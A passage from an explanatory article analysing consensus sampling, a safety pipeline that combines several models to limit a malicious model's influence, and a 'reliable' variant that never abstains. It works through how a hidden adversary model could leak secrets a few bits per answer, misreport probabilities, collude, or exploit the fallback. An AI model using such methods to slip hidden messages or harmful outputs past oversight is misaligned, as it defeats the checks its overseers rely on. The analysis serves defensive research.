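The two safe sources in that experiment have an overlap of about 87%. If the strings were 6,400 bits long, the same slight difference between the sources would reduce the overlap to about 11%, and at 64,000 bits it would be less than one in a million. Long texts have the same problem, since two models may both write excellent essays and still be very unlikely to write the same one. Kalai and colleagues took their idea from earlier work on copyright protection, which they cite as finding little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

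The fall may be less steep for real text, because a model that reads the first half of an essay tends to continue in the same style. Short, constrained answers are more promising, because models can easily overlap on a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or a person's name.

To make the models' distributions overlap for longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model that nobody suspects of hiding messages write every answer, using short hints from several large models. The distributions overlap if different hints lead the small model to similar answers. The small model could also be restricted to valid outputs, such as correct proofs, though it might rarely find one without hints. These ideas are untested.

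Developers also need models that don't share the same flaws, because the pipeline is unsafe on any prompt where all the models are unsafe. Models from different companies with different training data are more likely to fail independently, but less likely to produce the same outputs. Copies of one model can produce all the same outputs, but they also share its flaws.

Requiring agreement also limits what the pipeline can do. If only the strongest model could find a certain proof, the others would give it a tiny probability and the pipeline would reject it. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one model that stands out could also be the malicious one. For proofs, a checker such as Lean would be a better selector, since it would accept a correct proof no matter how unlikely the models were to produce it.

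The method's proof also assumes that models can't misreport their probabilities. Developers can check that the probabilities of all possible next words or word parts add up to 1, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

### Leakage over repeated use

A single answer can carry very little hidden information. Kalai and colleagues prove that the pipeline behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R drafts and the adversary could only choose one to return, or return none. The n·p bound therefore gives the same limit on risk.

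With R drafts and the option of returning nothing, the adversary has R + 1 choices, so each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With ten drafts, that is about 3.5 bits per answer. The card number in the image experiment takes 67 bits, so 20 answers could be enough to leak it.

Risk accumulates over many answers in the same way. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that arises only when several answers are combined, or harm from a technology's effects on society.

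### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The method runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s candidates that came closest to acceptance. For each, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the largest total. The paper argues that abstention is unacceptable in ordinary work such as medical diagnosis, where users need an answer.

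Its limit on risk is

**R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × risk of the fallback**

The second term is negligible only when the original method would rarely have abstained, because (1 − Z)ᴿ is the chance of that abstention. The paper treats the term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks towards zero as R grows. If Z is one in a million, though, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still 99.999% after ten rounds, and nearly all the risk comes from the fallback.

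The fallback can even favour an adversary. Suppose there are two safe models that never write the same text, one adversary that always gives the same harmful answer, and two rounds. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain. Reliable Consensus Sampling shortlists both candidates and returns the one with the highest probability under any single model. The adversary assigns its answer a probability of 100%, so that answer is returned whenever it comes up, which is 56% of the time. Picking one model at random would return it only 33% of the time.

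The paper reports much better results than this example suggests. Its main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so an abstention lowers it as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The next table shows abstentions and unsafe answers separately.

| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
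| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version answers far more requests, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But unsafe models also answer more requests, roughly twice as many in two of the three situations. The original method would be better where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

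Neither column measures harm directly. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling accepts it if the safe models would probably have written it too. The experiments also simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones, so the results may not apply to models with real hidden aims.

The paper adds a feedback step. When someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the pipeline identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, this identified unsafe models correctly about 90% of the time. But the step depends on someone recognising the harm, and consensus sampling was meant to make that unnecessary.

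A pipeline that must always answer could instead pass the request to a weaker model that the developer trusts, much as Anthropic does when its classifiers block a request to Fable. The fallback would add no more than the weaker model's risk, though the answer might be worse.
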